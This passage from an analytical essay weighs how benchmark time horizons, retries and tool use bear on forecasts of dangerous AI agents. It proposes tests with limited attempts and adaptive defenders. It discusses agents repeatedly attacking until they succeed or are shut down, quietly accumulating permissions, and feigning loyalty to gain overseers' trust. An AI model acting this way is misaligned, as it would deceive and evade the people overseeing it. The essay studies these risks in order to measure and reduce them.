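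Some critics think the gap between benchmarks and real work is far larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes.

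Part of this difference probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours at a success rate of only 50%, and the 80% horizon has to be shorter. Horizons at high success rates are also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests at a company fail regardless of length, perhaps because the instructions are unclear. With k = 1, the 80% horizon would then be one sixteenth of H instead of one quarter. If 25% failed regardless of length, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how reliably agents do everyday work, but weak evidence about how long a task they can manage when the request is clear.

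### When an agent can succeed by trying again

Foresight is only one way to reach a distant goal, so even a perfect measure of lookahead would not be enough to determine how dangerous an agent is. An agent can also try something, see what happens and try again. How well this works depends on how much a mistake sets the agent back.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of ending the agent's chances for good, for example because someone notices and shuts it down. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its overall chance of success is

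p / (p + q(1 − p))

Better foresight would raise p. The table compares an agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts with one that succeeds on 20%:

| Chance that a failure is final | Overall success with p = 5% | Overall success with p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 71% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% |

An agent with less foresight takes longer but still nearly always succeeds when failures have few consequences and it can keep trying. But if every failure is final, an agent with four times the chance of success per attempt is four times as likely to succeed. Forecasters who assume that harm requires deep planning will therefore underestimate the risk from agents that can easily retry. Leading models already do very well in tests of autonomous hacking, where an agent can often try again, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a perfect score on one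 such test.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often too optimistic. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts of the same kind would not have helped. Iteration works best when each failure gives the agent useful information and the agent interprets it correctly. Epoch AI's pilot experiment did not meet both of these conditions.

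Tools can also replace foresight. An agent that can write code can write a program to search through possible moves instead of doing so in its own reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did this in some ARC-AGI-3 games, and an outside search program made the chess model of Schultz and colleagues stronger. The finding that models relied mainly on shallow search in four-in-a-row is therefore limited reassurance about an agent with a computer. The agent may be able to plan a delivery route or a sequence of software changes far better than we would expect from its written analysis.

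A search program needs rules that predict what each action will do. Chess has such rules, and an engineer can often test changes safely on a copy of a computer system. Nobody has a comparable simulator for how a regulator, a rival company or a suspicious colleague will react over several months. An agent could write down its guesses about these reactions and search through them, but a deeper search would not correct a bad guess. It might make the agent more confident in a plan that fails the first time someone reacts unexpectedly.

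Opponents who adapt also make iteration harder. After a failed attack, defenders may repair the weakness, watch more closely or cut off the agent's access. These responses lower p and raise q, so later attempts are less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. An agent that foresees them can choose its first move accordingly, while one that learns only from failure may reveal its intentions before it has learned enough. Foresight also matters for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a stranger or releasing private information, because the agent has to get them right the first time.

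Few measurements exist at 99% reliability. With k = 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them. Forecasts about agents that must avoid even one visible mistake are therefore extrapolated from much lower success rates.

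Some harmful behaviour may need neither lookahead nor repeated attempts. An agent trained on many kinds of work could learn that extra permissions are usually useful and accept them whenever it can, much as a chess player castles early without calculating what follows. Over months, it might acquire a great deal of access without planning to. A person who wants to cause harm can also supply the plan and have the agent carry it out. In that case, the agent's reliability over a long task matters more than its ability to plan.

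The scenarios that worry Carlsmith and Cohen et al. depend more on foresight. An agent that behaves well for a long time to gain people's trust gives up something now for a benefit much later, as a chess player does in a sacrifice. A player who judges only the next position will rarely make a sacrifice unless it resembles one they already know. Language models have read many stories about people who feign loyalty, so an agent might imitate that strategy without planning it. But a copied strategy is less likely to work when the overseers do something the stories don't cover. Evidence of weak lookahead should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk from patient, adaptive deception more than their estimate of the risk from misuse or accidents.

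### What forecasters could measure directly

A forecaster can avoid much of this inference by testing agents in conditions that resemble the harm in question. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes benchmarks, which measure a system in isolation, from broader testing, which also covers controlled settings with users and real use. For dangerous activities, testers usually can't go beyond a realistic simulation, but one with supervisors, incomplete information and several ways to fail would still be more informative than another mathematics score.

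Testers should vary the consequences of mistakes, among other conditions. They could give an agent the same task with unlimited attempts, with a few attempts, and with a single attempt that it can't undo. If the agent succeeds much less often with a single attempt than with unlimited attempts, it depends on iteration, and limiting its retries or requiring approval for irreversible actions would reduce the risk. If its success rate hardly changes, those safeguards will reduce the risk less. Testers could also run each condition with and without letting the agent write and execute code, which would show how much of its planning comes from software.

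Tests also need opponents who adapt. An agent that finds a weakness in fixed defences can keep exploiting it, whereas a human team could change its defences after each attempt. Testers would record how often the agent succeeds, how many times it fails first and whether the defenders notice it before it reaches its goal. They could use these figures to estimate p and q for the task that matters, which they can't do with any general index.

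Results from everyday use would help check the simulations. Naam argues that AI companies should publish how often their agents succeed at real internal work, as OpenAI has begun to do and Google is starting to. These records would be most useful if they separated tasks by length, whether software could check the answer, and whether a person had to step in. If a company also recorded the mistakes its staff could not reverse, forecasters would have their first direct estimate of how often agents make such mistakes.
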